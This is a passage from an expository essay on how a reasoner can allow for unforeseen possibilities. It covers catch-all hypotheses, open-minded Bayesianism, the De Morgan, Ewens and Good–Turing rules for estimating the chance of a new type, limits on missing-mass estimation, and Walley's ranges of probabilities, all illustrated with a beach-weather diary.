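Depending on the likelihood she assigns to "something else", the same five tests leave her almost certain that the kitchen is careless or almost certain that carelessness is not the explanation. She can't work out that likelihood by thinking harder, because it is an average over all the hypotheses "something else" contains, weighted by how probable each one is, and she has neither the list nor the weights. Contaminated test strips would make five positives certain, while an exceptionally clean kitchen would make their probability less than one in ten billion.

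The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, concluded in 1990 that the probability of the catch-all is utterly intractable and that scientists need not try to calculate it. They can still compare specific explanations without it. In every row of the table, a careless kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, because the catch-all changes both probabilities by the same proportion.

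### Leaving the number blank

Wenmackers and Romeijn build a theory on these ratios, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. In what they call its vocal version, the agent gives the catch-all a prior probability τ and a likelihood x(E), but leaves both as symbols. The listed hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. If pᵢ is the prior that hypothesis Hᵢ would have had on a complete list, then

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) pᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) / [(1 − τ) Σⱼ pⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) + τ x(E)],

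where Σⱼ means the sum over all the listed hypotheses. Nobody can turn this into a number. But for any two listed hypotheses the denominator is the same, so both it and the factor 1 − τ cancel when the agent divides one probability by the other. In the silent version, she does not mention the catch-all and states every probability on the supposition that the truth is on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid in which she stays silent until someone proposes a new hypothesis, and then becomes vocal for as long as it takes to shave it off.

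The inspector's example shows why they want this. Her result was very improbable under both of her hypotheses, so she thinks of a third, that the test strips were contaminated and would have turned positive whatever she tested. She goes back and gives it the same prior as the other two. Since it makes five positives certain, it comes out 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Among the three hypotheses, the probability of a careless kitchen has fallen from near certainty to about 0.0003, although she has not tested another dish.

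Ordinary conditioning cannot reproduce this, because she has already conditioned on the five results and doing so again changes nothing. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this as the problem of old evidence in 1980, pointing out that scientists often count facts they have long known in favour of a new theory. On Wenmackers and Romeijn's account, old evidence can bear on a new theory because the list of hypotheses has changed.

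They accept that this has a drawback, since all the agent's probabilities now depend on the assumption that the truth is on her list. Such probabilities are enough for ranking explanations but not for deciding whether to close the restaurant. For that decision, the inspector needs to know how likely it is that the kitchen is careless, not just how likely this is if her three hypotheses cover everything.

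Wenmackers and Romeijn say that leaving τ blank also answers Earman's worry about shrinking shares, because a catch-all with no definite size cannot run out. Sterkenburg and de Heide find this hard to interpret. If τ has a definite value that the agent does not know, it still limits how much probability she can give to new hypotheses. If it has no definite value, nothing limits her, which creates a different problem.

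If a standard Bayesian has the true hypothesis on her list, then with probability 1 her predictions come ever closer to the true probabilities as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an open-minded Bayesian can lose this guarantee of long-run learning. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent already has the correct hypothesis. People keep proposing new hypotheses, each of which implies that the next toss will certainly be tails, and she gives each new one a probability of 0.2. Her probability for tails then keeps returning to 0.2 or more, when it should settle at 0.1. The guarantee holds if people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses, but she cannot know that they will.

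Fixing the size of the catch-all does not solve this, because people can fit a hypothesis to evidence they have already seen. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. A hypothesis written afterwards to imply exactly that sequence has a likelihood of 1. Even if its prior is a thousandth of the fair coin's, it ends up about a thousand times as probable. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a case in which such hypotheses, added at long enough intervals, are certain to prevent convergence, even though each takes a smaller share of a limited catch-all than the one before.

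Their remedy is to limit the total and also to stop new hypotheses from gaining support from old evidence. The agent gives the old evidence the same likelihood under a new hypothesis that she gave it at the time. The new hypothesis then gains nothing on her existing ones until new evidence arrives, and she again converges on the truth in her predictions of the next outcome. But this also removes what made the theory attractive, because the inspector's five positives would no longer support the idea of contaminated strips. She would have to keep testing, with each further positive favouring contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five to one. That seems too strict in her case, since contaminated strips are an ordinary explanation that nobody had to tailor to the results. No version of the theory separates such explanations from the tailored ones, so she must either discount the old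 evidence for both or trust it for both.

### Everything else there is, or what she may have left out

Steele and Stefánsson raise a deeper objection about what the catch-all means. If it stands for every possibility not on the agent's list, it is the set of all possibilities minus her list. To understand it, she would seem to need to grasp the full set. But she cannot conceive of some of the possibilities in that set, and the notion of a set of all possibilities may not even be coherent.

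They doubt that anyone can have in mind all the other ways the world might be, but they do not object to the catch-all being vague. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may well consider that "some unusual road incident" could occur, without listing collisions, swooping magpies and so on. She can still give it a probability and prefer to be in a car if it happens.

Open-minded Bayesianism avoids the objection when every possible result of observation is known. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions over those results. The set of all possibilities is then the set of all such functions, which is mathematically well defined, and the catch-all contains those that no listed hypothesis covers. The inspector can use this definition because she knows every possible result of a test. It cannot help someone whose list of results is incomplete, and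 Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that they have not dealt with changes to that list. Their method therefore suits unforeseen explanations better than unforeseen events such as mist.

Steele and Stefánsson respond by distinguishing two kinds of catch-all. An objective catch-all contains everything missing from the agent's list. A subjective catch-all stands for the possibilities she cannot specify but thinks she may have left out. When the woman considers only sun and cloud and doesn't suspect that she has missed anything, she has no subjective catch-all, but the objective one still contains mist.

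A modeller can add an objective catch-all to her table without supposing that the agent understands it, by giving it probability zero. Steele and Stefánsson think this is useful for some purposes, but leave it out of their general model, which keeps to the agent's point of view.

They do use a subjective catch-all for an agent who suspects a gap, and they think she can reason about it much as the cyclist reasons about road incidents. The cyclist leaves out the details because they would not affect her choice, while the woman at the beach would like to include them but can't. Such an agent may still know something relevant. For example, a policy-maker considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere cannot list all the side effects, but knows how often earlier large technologies had effects that nobody foresaw.

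### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson thinks the catch-all is an ordinary event, though critics have treated it as a special case. Her example is someone who has received a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or poems, and has never heard of short stories. On the orthodox Bayesian view that de Canson defends, the whole state space stands for what is necessarily true, and it is not necessarily true that a book is either a novel or poems. The rules of probability require anyone who gives a probability to an event to give one to its negation. The recipient must therefore already have a probability for the catch-all, "neither a novel nor poems", just as someone who considers whether it will rain must have one for its not raining. Because these rules already require the catch-all, a theorist does not have to add it in case the recipient later becomes aware of more possibilities.

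When the recipient hears of short stories, the placeholder event splits into "short stories" and "something else again". If she instead learns that poems can be in prose or verse, "poems" splits into "prose poems" and "verse poems". On de Canson's refinement view, all awareness growth consists of splitting existing events like this.

De Canson also replies to the objection that nobody can put a probability on an event without content. An agent can know something about the catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think that the book is neither a novel nor poems, and she may find this easier to judge than whether a novel is more likely than poems. Likewise, a physicist who has read about the many theories that scientists once accepted and later abandoned may be confident that nobody has yet proposed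 the right theory.

De Canson also finds no clear line between catch-alls and other events. The recipient can't list every novel, or every book that is neither a novel nor poems, but she would recognise an example of either. A layperson who hears that physicists are considering supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands these theories no better than "some other theory". If lack of content or evidence were a reason to exclude an event, Bayesians would have to exclude many that they routinely use.

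This shows that catch-alls are not always intractable, but it does not supply the inspector's missing likelihood. The recipient could judge "something else" because she knew how her friend chooses books, whereas the inspector has no comparable knowledge of what produces five positives when neither of her hypotheses is true. De Canson can fairly reply that an ordinary hypothesis may be just as hard to judge, and mentions sets of probabilities as an option worth exploring for such cases.

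The refinement view has more trouble with someone who doesn't suspect that they have overlooked a possibility. De Canson considers a recipient who is convinced that every book must be a novel or poems. This person thinks a claim is necessarily true when it could be false, and so lacks the perfect grasp of logic that orthodox Bayesianism demands. De Canson regards this as the problem of logical omniscience, an old problem with the orthodox view, rather than a new one about awareness.

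But a reasoner can get into difficulty without holding a false conviction. The woman who gave sun and cloud 0.5 each had not thought about other weather. On the refinement view, she also had a catch-all event. If its probability was zero, mist must also start at zero when she thinks of it, since part of an event cannot be more probable than the whole. If its probability was positive, sun and cloud cannot have had 0.5 each, though she acted as if they did. The view describes how a reasoner who kept some probability back could take mist into account, but not what happened to this woman. An account of ideal rationality may not need to describe her case.

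### Is the list complete again?

With the catch-all included, {sunny, clouded, ??} is a partition, so the agent's list again meets the requirement of completeness. The standard rules for betting and learning therefore work again. This is also why Steele and Stefánsson remark that an agent who expects her list to expand is, formally, expecting to refine her catch-all. The silent version of open-minded Bayesianism drops the completeness requirement, letting the agent reason with a list that she admits may be incomplete, but in return she gives up unconditional probabilities.

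A complete partition can still be too coarse. Jellyfish can turn up on a sunny day, so they do not belong under "??". A woman who suspects she has overlooked something like this also needs a placeholder inside "sunny". Steele and Stefánsson allow for such local catch-alls. For instance, the policy-maker might divide "the particles cause severe smog" into smog with nothing else changed and smog with some other change that nobody can yet describe.

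The catch-all is too coarse to settle how good an option would be, which decision theorists usually want each state to do. "Sunny" does this for the woman, at least on her own view, because a sunny beach is worth 10 to her. But "??" covers both mist and any pleasant weather she may have overlooked, so any value she gives to a beach day under it is an average over possibilities she has not thought of. The rules of probability also don't determine whether "??" should get a probability of 0.2 or 0.02, so she must look to her record of past surprises for a reason to choose.

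## Estimating the chance of something new from past surprises

Suppose the woman has kept a diary of her last ten visits to the beach. It was sunny on six of them, cloudy on three and misty on one, and until the misty visit she had never thought of mist. These counts can help her estimate the probability of "??", because she can count how often something new has turned up even though she can't describe what will turn up next. Statisticians call estimating this probability the species sampling problem, after the naturalist in unfamiliar country who wonders whether the next animal will be of a kind he has not yet seen. The best-known rules give a chance of 1/14, 1/11 or 1/10 that her next visit will bring a new type of weather. These figures are close, but the rules rest on different reasoning and can give very different figures for other diaries.

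### De Morgan's extra category

The oldest rule adapts one that Laplace devised for a complete list. If there are t possible types, and type j has turned up nⱼ times in n observations, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of (nⱼ + 1)/(n + t) next time. For sun, cloud and mist, this comes to 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13, which leaves nothing for any other weather. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, recounts how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan changed the rule in 1838 to allow for sorts that had not yet come up. De Morgan added one more category, which raises the denominator by one:

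P(type j) = (nⱼ + 1)/(n + t + 1) and P(new type) = 1/(n + t + 1).

The woman's probabilities become 7/14, 4/14 and 2/14, with 1/14 for something new.

De Morgan took t to be the number of types in the sample so far, which is 3 here. Zabell thinks it more natural to fix t at the number of types the observer knew beforehand. The woman knew of sun and cloud, so on this reading t is 2 and the chance of something new is 1/13. Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and one ball of a different colour for each known type. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. After n draws the urn holds n + t + 1 balls, one of which is black.

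### The Hoppe urn and the Ewens rule

Now suppose the urn starts with only the black ball, and that this ball has a weight θ, which makes it more or less likely to come out than a coloured ball of weight 1. Fred Hoppe drew attention to this urn in 1984. It leads to a formula that the geneticist Warren Ewens had published in 1972. After n draws the total weight is n + θ, so

P(type j) = nⱼ/(n + θ) and P(new type) = θ/(n + θ).

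With θ = 1, the woman gives sun a probability of 6/11, cloud 3/11, mist 1/11 and something new 1/11. With θ = 5, the probability of something new would be 5/15, or one in three, so she needs a reason to choose one value over another. She can use the number of types she has found as a rough guide. The probability of a new type is θ/θ on the first visit, θ/(θ + 1) on the second and so on, and the sum of these probabilities is the number of types she should expect. Over ten visits, the sum is 2.9 for θ = 1 and 5.8 for θ = 5. Her three types fit θ = 1 better, although ten visits are too few to rule out other values.

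### Good–Turing: counting the types seen once

Alan Turing realised while breaking codes in the Second World War that counting how many types have turned up once, how many twice, and so on is informative. His assistant I. J. Good published the resulting method in 1953. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one observation at a time. The woman covers up each diary entry in turn and asks whether that day's weather would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nine. Only the weather on the misty visit would have been new, so she estimates the chance of something new as 1/10. In general, the Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of observations.

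What she is estimating is the missing mass, the total probability of all the types that have not yet turned up. A type with probability p turns up exactly once in n observations with probability n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding over all types, seen or unseen, gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is also the average missing mass after n − 1 observations, because the type has a (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of not having appeared by then, and it adds p to the missing mass if it has not. On average, the estimate therefore exactly equals the missing mass for a diary one entry shorter.

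The rules differ most in how their estimates change with the number of past surprises. The table compares the woman's diary with one in which every visit had the same weather and one in which no two visits did. Here, De Morgan's t is the number of types in the diary.

| Ten visits | De Morgan | Ewens, θ = 1 | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1/12 | 1/11 | 0 |
| Counts of 6, 3 and 1 | 1/14 | 1/11 | 1/10 |
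| All different | 1/21 | 1/11 | 1 |

De Morgan's version gives a lower chance of another surprise after a surprise on every visit than after hardly any, which is the wrong way round. The Ewens estimate does not depend on past surprises once θ is fixed. The Good–Turing estimate does, but too strongly for such a short diary. After ten identical visits it gives no chance of anything new, though ten visits are too few to rule that out. It also works poorly for types already seen. Chatterjee and colleagues extend it to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a type seen exactly once so far, which is twice the number of types seen exactly twice, divided by n. The woman has seen no type exactly twice, so the formula gives mist no chance of coming back.

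### Predicting without names

A Bayesian would want these rules to follow from beliefs the woman could have held before her first visit. When all the types are known, Bayesians usually start by assuming exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. "Sunny, sunny, clouded" is then as probable as "clouded, sunny, sunny". The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of observations reasons as if each type had a fixed but unknown frequency. But the woman could not have assigned a probability to "sunny, misty, clouded" before she had thought of mist.

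Zabell's solution, which draws on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, is to drop the names and record only which observations were alike. Suppose the clouds came on the third, sixth and ninth visits and the mist on the fifth. The diary then divides the visits into three groups: {1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10}, {3, 6, 9} and {5}. Before the first visit, someone who has never thought of mist can still understand the claim that the fifth visit will be unlike all the others. The possible ways of grouping the visits also form a complete list of mutually exclusive events, so she can spread probability over them in the standard way. For three visits there are five possible groupings. The Hoppe urn with θ = 1 gives them these probabilities:

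| Grouping of three visits | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |

Mathematicians call such a grouping a random partition. It is exchangeable if any two groupings with the same number of groups of each size are equally probable. In this example, the three groupings with one pair and one single visit are equally probable.

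Kingman proved a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem. Someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of groupings reasons as if she were drawing from a box of paints. Some colours make up fixed but unknown shares of the box, and there may be a remainder from which every draw yields a shade that never comes up again. She needs opinions only about the sizes of the shares, from largest to smallest, and need not know what the colours are. It follows that a newly discovered type either never returns or returns infinitely often. Zabell connects this to Richard Price's 1764 remark that the first appearance of an event shows that it is possible but gives no reason to expect it again.

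The Ewens rule follows from a particular choice of these opinions. With t types, a generalised version of Laplace's rule gives each type the probability (nⱼ + a)/(n + ta), where a is an amount added to every type's count. If t grows without limit while a shrinks so that ta stays equal to θ, the probability of a type already seen approaches nⱼ/(n + θ), and the total probability of all unseen types approaches θ/(n + θ). With θ = 1 and no types known beforehand, this is De Morgan's rule, which Zabell therefore considers far from arbitrary. But the symmetry alone does not lead to the Ewens rule. Zabell also holds that complete ignorance about the types justifies only the symmetry, and that any further restriction involves an assumption about them.

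### From bets to a prediction rule

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, works out which further assumptions are needed. In subjective expected utility theory, a person's probabilities are whatever numbers make sense of her choices between bets. Schipper supposes that the woman's choices fit this theory after any possible series of visits, and that discoveries do not change how much she values money. Four conditions then concern bets on groupings:

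- Symmetry: before the first visit, she is indifferent between equal bets on two groupings that have the same number of groups of each size.
- Openness: she does not treat any grouping as impossible.
- Known types: the value she places on a bet that a known type will come up next depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of visits so far.
- New types: the value she places on a bet that a new type will come up next depends only on how many types she has found and on the number of visits so far.

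Schipper proves that her choices meet all four conditions exactly when her probabilities follow the rule

P(type j) = (nⱼ − α)/(n + θ) and P(new type) = (αk + θ)/(n + θ).

Here k is the number of types found so far, α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Pitman and Zabell had studied this rule in the 1990s, and the proof uses a 1997 result of Zabell's. For each known type, a weight of α moves from that type to the chance of something new, so discoveries make further discoveries more likely. With θ = 1 and α = 1/2, the woman's chance of new weather is 2.5/11, or about 0.23. It would be 0.14 if the weather had been the same on all ten visits and 0.55 if it had been different each time. If the value of a bet on a new type depends only on the number of visits, α must be 0, which gives the Ewens rule.

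We can work out α and θ from the prices she would pay for bets. Suppose that her second and third visits had the same weather, her first had different weather, and she values money in proportion to its amount. If she would pay 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if the fourth visit brings new weather, and 0.125 for one that pays 1 if it brings the same weather as the first, then α is 1/2 and θ is 1. But the theorem does not determine what her prices should be. With α = 0 and θ = 100, she would meet every condition and still give new weather a probability of 100/110 after her ten visits.

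The conditions on known and new types are also more restrictive than they look. A diary with counts of 4, 3 and 3 has as many types as hers, so the chance of something new must be the same, even though the diary contains no singletons and the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero. Zabell gives a reason to doubt the condition on known types. Suppose someone knows that a die favours one face and that the other five are equally likely, but doesn't know which face is favoured. Face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If each of the other faces came up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and the chance of throwing it again is about 0.2. If face 2 came up 40 times, face 1 is one of the other five, and its chance, estimated from their combined record, is 0.12. Face 1 has the same count in both cases, so its chance also depends on the counts of the other faces.

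Schipper acknowledges other limits. The woman must consider new types possible from the start, so the theorem does not apply to someone who first suspects a gap after a surprise. She must also believe that new types will never run out. With θ = 1, she expects about 5 types in a hundred visits and 7.5 in a thousand, and the number rises without limit. The theory also covers only whether something new occurs, not what it is or how it might change her understanding of everything else.

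### How far to trust the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate does not depend on anyone's prices, so we can ask how far it is likely to be from the true missing mass. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most 5/(n − 2), however many types there are and whatever their probabilities. They credit Robbins with a tighter limit of 1/n. Under Robbins's limit, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most about 0.03 for a thousand observations. For the woman's ten visits, the limit is 0.32, which is too large to show whether her estimate of 0.1 is close.

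A better formula would not help much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that for large samples the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no other method can bring it below 0.25/n. A perfect method could therefore reduce the typical error in the worst case by no more than about 36%. The paper also gives an approximate error for particular counts, which suggests a typical error of about 0.1 for the woman's counts, as large as the estimate itself.

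A large sample is also unlikely to leave much more probability unseen than the average for samples of its size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound from earlier work on this unseen probability, called the missing mass. With n observations, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e raised to the power −ε²n. For an excess of 0.1, the bound is about one in 22,000 with a thousand observations and about 90% with ten.

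These results limit the absolute error, but not the error relative to the missing mass. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the missing mass is 0.1, but it matters a lot if the missing mass is 0.0001 and an unforeseen event could be disastrous. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no method can make the relative error shrink to zero for every distribution of types as the sample grows.

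Their proof uses pairs of distributions that the observer may be unable to tell apart. The probability is split into portions, each half the size of the one before, and each portion is divided between two types in the ratio 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. Sometimes a sample includes one type from a portion but misses the other, along with every type in the smaller portions. The same sample can arise whichever way the portion was divided, but the missing mass is 1.75 times the portion's probability in one case and 1.25 times in the other. Any method must give the same estimate for the same sample, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the division at each step to exploit the method's weaknesses, which produces a distribution on which it keeps failing. They guarantee only small failures, a relative error of at least 0.01% with a probability of at least 0.01%,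 though they did not try to find the largest possible figures.

Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a simpler proof that every method fails in this way for distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process, the probability model behind the Ewens rule. With θ = 1, the probability that the missing mass is greater than x after n observations is (1 − x)ⁿ. After ten visits, the woman's average estimate of the missing mass is 1/11, but she should think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is above 0.21 and a 10% chance that it is below 0.011. After a thousand visits, these limits fall to 0.0023 and 0.0001, but the upper one is still about twenty times the lower. The Ewens rule therefore gives her an exact probability for her next bet, but even within its own model she can never be sure of estimating the missing mass to within a small percentage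 error.

The Good–Turing estimate does better when there are many rare types whose probabilities fall off slowly, in a pattern called a power law. Ayed and colleagues show that its relative error then shrinks to zero, at the fastest rate any method can achieve for power laws in general. The error can still shrink slowly, and in one typical case halving it takes sixteen times as many observations. The woman would also need a reason to think weather follows a power law, because a sample does not show how quickly the probabilities of unseen types fall off.

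### Looking further ahead

The missing mass concerns only the next observation. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second expedition might find. The missing mass does not answer this, since a missing mass of 0.1 could belong to one fairly common species or to a thousand very rare ones. The classic method is the Good–Toulmin estimate. If Φₖ is the number of types seen exactly k times, and the second expedition is r times as long as the first, the expected number of new types is

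rΦ₁ − r²Φ₂ + r³Φ₃ − r⁴Φ₄ + …

The woman has one type seen once, one seen three times and one seen six times, so her estimate is r + r³ − r⁶. For ten more visits, r is 1 and she should expect one new type. For twenty more, r is 2 and the formula gives 2 + 8 − 64 = −54, because the powers of r magnify any chance variation in the counts. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that.

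*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) divides the future into three ranges. Until the sample doubles, the Good–Toulmin estimate is close to the best available. Other methods can predict somewhat further, but their reach grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Predicting beyond that requires an assumption about the unseen types, such as a power law. If k types have been seen so far, Eriksson's method for a power law predicts k × ((1 + r)ᵃ − 1) new types, where r is the ratio of future observations to past ones and a is the share of known types seen exactly once. For the woman a is 1/3, so she would expect about 3.5 new types over the next ninety visits. The Ewens rule with θ = 1 predicts 2.3, and she can't determine from her ten entries which assumption is right.

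### Does future novelty resemble past novelty?

The error guarantees hold only if the observations are independent and come from a source that does not change. If the woman had gone on ten consecutive days, a single bank of mist could have caused several entries, and she could not rely on a diary kept in July to estimate the chance of something new in January. Discoveries can also come in clusters. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in one cave, so that an explorer finds either all of them or none. However long he searches without finding the cave, he cannot tell from his record how many species are inside. Eriksson deals with milder clustering by treating each day's catch, rather than each animal, as an independent observation and limiting how many species one catch can contain. This works for packs of trading cards, which hold a fixed number of cards. A limit is harder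 to set for something like the first microscope, which revealed a great many kinds of organism at once.

Estimates based on past surprises can become unreliable if the source of those surprises changes. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of discovery by AI, applies the Good–Turing estimate to a system that generates candidate discoveries. The estimate gives the chance that the system in its current state will produce something not in the current batch. If the system changes, the old batch no longer supports the estimate. Predictions about human inventions have the same problem. Schipper hopes prediction rules can help with such predictions, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. But the black ball in Zabell's urn keeps the same weight, whereas new instruments and methods may change how often inventors come up with something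 new.

Whether past and future circumstances are similar enough can depend on who is judging. Schipper observes that an inventor will see her discovery as unique, while an agency that funds hundreds of laboratories may reasonably treat the laboratories as alike. The agency can then estimate how often its grants will lead to something new, even if no inventor would accept that estimate for her own project.

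The estimate also depends on how the woman sorts what she sees. If she had divided her three cloudy visits into drizzle, thunder and dry overcast, she would have four singletons instead of one, and her estimate would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The same weather gives a higher estimate because "new type" now means something narrower. She should therefore choose categories that matter for her decision before she counts. Even then, she cannot be sure how to classify weather she has never imagined. Peter Walley's models use ranges of probabilities and aim to make predictions depend less on the list of categories.

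### Past discoveries as evidence of present unawareness

The counting rules assume that the observer already allows for something new. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, ask what could justify allowing for it. They model people as players in a game who may each know only part of it. A player believes whatever is true in every course of play she considers possible. Since she is aware of everything in her own version of the game, she cannot, in this sense, believe that she is unaware of something, even when she is. Halpern and Rêgo's logic allows an agent to doubt that she is aware of everything, but it doesn't give her a reason to.

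Grant and Quiggin use induction, which draws general conclusions from past cases, to argue that people have reason to think they are unaware of some possibilities. They count a claim as having inductive support from history if a person has found it true in the past and never found it false. Everyone has discovered possibilities they had not considered, which supports the claim that this will happen again, and therefore that there are things they are unaware of now. Similarly, if a claim is true of some people and false of none, this supports the claim that it is true of everyone. A player can see that others have overlooked possibilities that she is aware of, so she has reason to think she has overlooked some too.

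The argument gives the woman a reason to keep a "??" column, but not a number to put in it, because one discovery in forty years meets the historical test just as well as one a week. The test can also mislead when the possibilities run out. A child learning to read may discover 26 letters one after another, and by the end, history seems to support expecting a 27th. The Good–Turing estimate handles this case better. As the child keeps reading, she sees even the rare letters repeatedly, so the singletons disappear and the estimate falls to zero. The evidence therefore includes how often old types come back, as well as the number of past surprises.

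The argument from other people needs similar care, because a botanist may have good reason to think she has overlooked fewer local plants than her visitors have. Still, both arguments give an agent reason not to assume her list is complete just because she cannot think of anything to add.

### How much the new thing would matter

Even a reliable estimate of how often new things turn up does not tell an agent how good or bad they will be. The woman values a sunny beach at 10, a cloudy one at 2, a misty one at 0 and a day at home at 5. Let v be the value of a beach day in weather she has not thought of. With the Ewens probabilities, the beach is worth

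(6 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × v)/11 = 6 + v/11.

She should go if the new weather is no worse than mist. She should stay at home only if v is below −11, which is far worse than anything in her diary. She can calculate the 11 in this formula from her counts, but they contain no information about v. *NOVA* has a similar limitation, because the generator may produce invalid candidates, which the Good–Turing estimate counts as new along with the valid ones.

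She could estimate v by averaging the values of her past surprises, but her diary contains only one, the mist, which she values at 0. She would learn more about common surprises from a longer diary, but rare ones can dominate the average. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on each visit has a 99% chance of not appearing in ten visits. If its value is −20,000, it lowers the expected value of every visit by 20, which is more than enough to keep her at home.

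## Representing ignorance with ranges instead of single probabilities

The woman's diary gave her several estimates of the chance of new weather, but ten entries are too few to determine which one to use. Some economists, statisticians and computer scientists would therefore advise her to state a range of probabilities instead of choosing one, with a wider range the less she knows.

Svetlova and van Elst compare two coins. One has passed extensive tests for fairness, and nobody knows anything about the other. Someone who must give a single probability will say 0.5 for heads in both cases, although only the figure for the tested coin rests on evidence. If she can use ranges, she might keep 0.5 for the tested coin and give the other "between 0.45 and 0.55".

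In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that many people would rather bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know than on one whose mix they don't. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains this with a credal set, a set of probability functions that contains every mixture of its members. Suppose half the balls in one urn are red, and the probability of red in the other lies anywhere between a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.6. A cautious person who values each bet by its worst case will pay 50 for a bet that pays 100 if she draws red from the first urn, but only 40 for the same bet on the second. She will also pay only 40 for a bet against red on the second urn, and no single probability of red could explain both prices.

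Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In both examples the person knows every possible outcome, so neither example shows whether ranges help with outcomes missing from the list.

### Walley's range for new weather

In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a model that produces ranges from counts. Laplace's rule adds 1 to the count of every type on the list. Walley instead adds a fixed total, s, and leaves open how the types share it. If type j gets a share gⱼ, its probability next time is (nⱼ + s gⱼ)/(n + s). It is lowest when type j gets none of s and highest when it gets all of it:

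lower probability = nⱼ/(n + s) and upper probability = (nⱼ + s)/(n + s).

With s = 1, the woman's ten visits give these ranges:

| Next visit | Count | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 6 | 6/11 | 7/11 |
| Clouded | 3 | 3/11 | 4/11 |
| Misty | 1 | 1/11 | 2/11 |
| Anything new | 0 | 0 | 1/11 |

The last range includes De Morgan's 1/14 and every Ewens estimate with θ between 0 and 1, but narrowly excludes the Good–Turing estimate of 1/10.

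The model's main attraction is that these answers do not depend on how finely she divides the types she has not seen. Laplace's rule gives different answers when she lists more types, because it adds 1 to the count of each type on the list.

| Unseen types on her list | Laplace: sunny | Laplace: anything new | Walley: sunny | Walley: anything new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One placeholder | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.09 |
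| Two types | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.09 |
| Seven types | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.09 |

In Walley's model, the unseen types can together receive none of s or all of it, however many there are. The range for a group of types she has seen doesn't depend on their number either. If she divides her three cloudy visits into drizzle, thunder and dry overcast, the range for "some kind of cloud" is still 3/11 to 4/11, and the range for anything new also stays the same. The same division raised her Good–Turing estimate from 0.1 to 0.4.

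This stability has a drawback. An event's range depends only on how often that event has happened, and weather she has never seen has happened zero times. Even if all ten visits had brought different weather, the range for anything new would still be 0 to 1/11. She could instead sort her actual visits into those that surprised her and those that did not, which gives a range of 1/11 to 2/11 for another surprise. But then the range depends on how she frames the question, and the model would treat the chance of a surprise as constant even if she were running out of things to discover.

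She also has to choose s. With s = 2, the upper probability of new weather rises to 1/6. She no longer needs an exact probability for unforeseen events, but she still needs a reason to choose one upper limit over another.

### Discovering new actions as well as new outcomes

*Learning under unawareness* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2022) presents a similar model for someone who discovers new actions as well as new outcomes. For example, a dermatologist might test creams by putting every cream she knows on a different patch of each patient's skin. In the model, every possible cream would have a definite effect on each patient, but she sees only the effects of the creams she knows.

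Her set of known actions grows when she hears of another cream. The model includes no explanation of how she hears of it, and she may never hear of some creams. Her set of consequences contains those she knew at the start, those she has observed since, and a placeholder, θₜ, for any consequence not yet listed at time t. (This is unrelated to the θ of the Ewens rule.) A state assigns one consequence to each known action, so with m known creams and k consequences, counting the placeholder, there are kᵐ states.

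Suppose she knows only cream a and one result, "heals". She has two states, one in which cream a heals and one in which it does something unforeseen. The next patient can change this in several ways.

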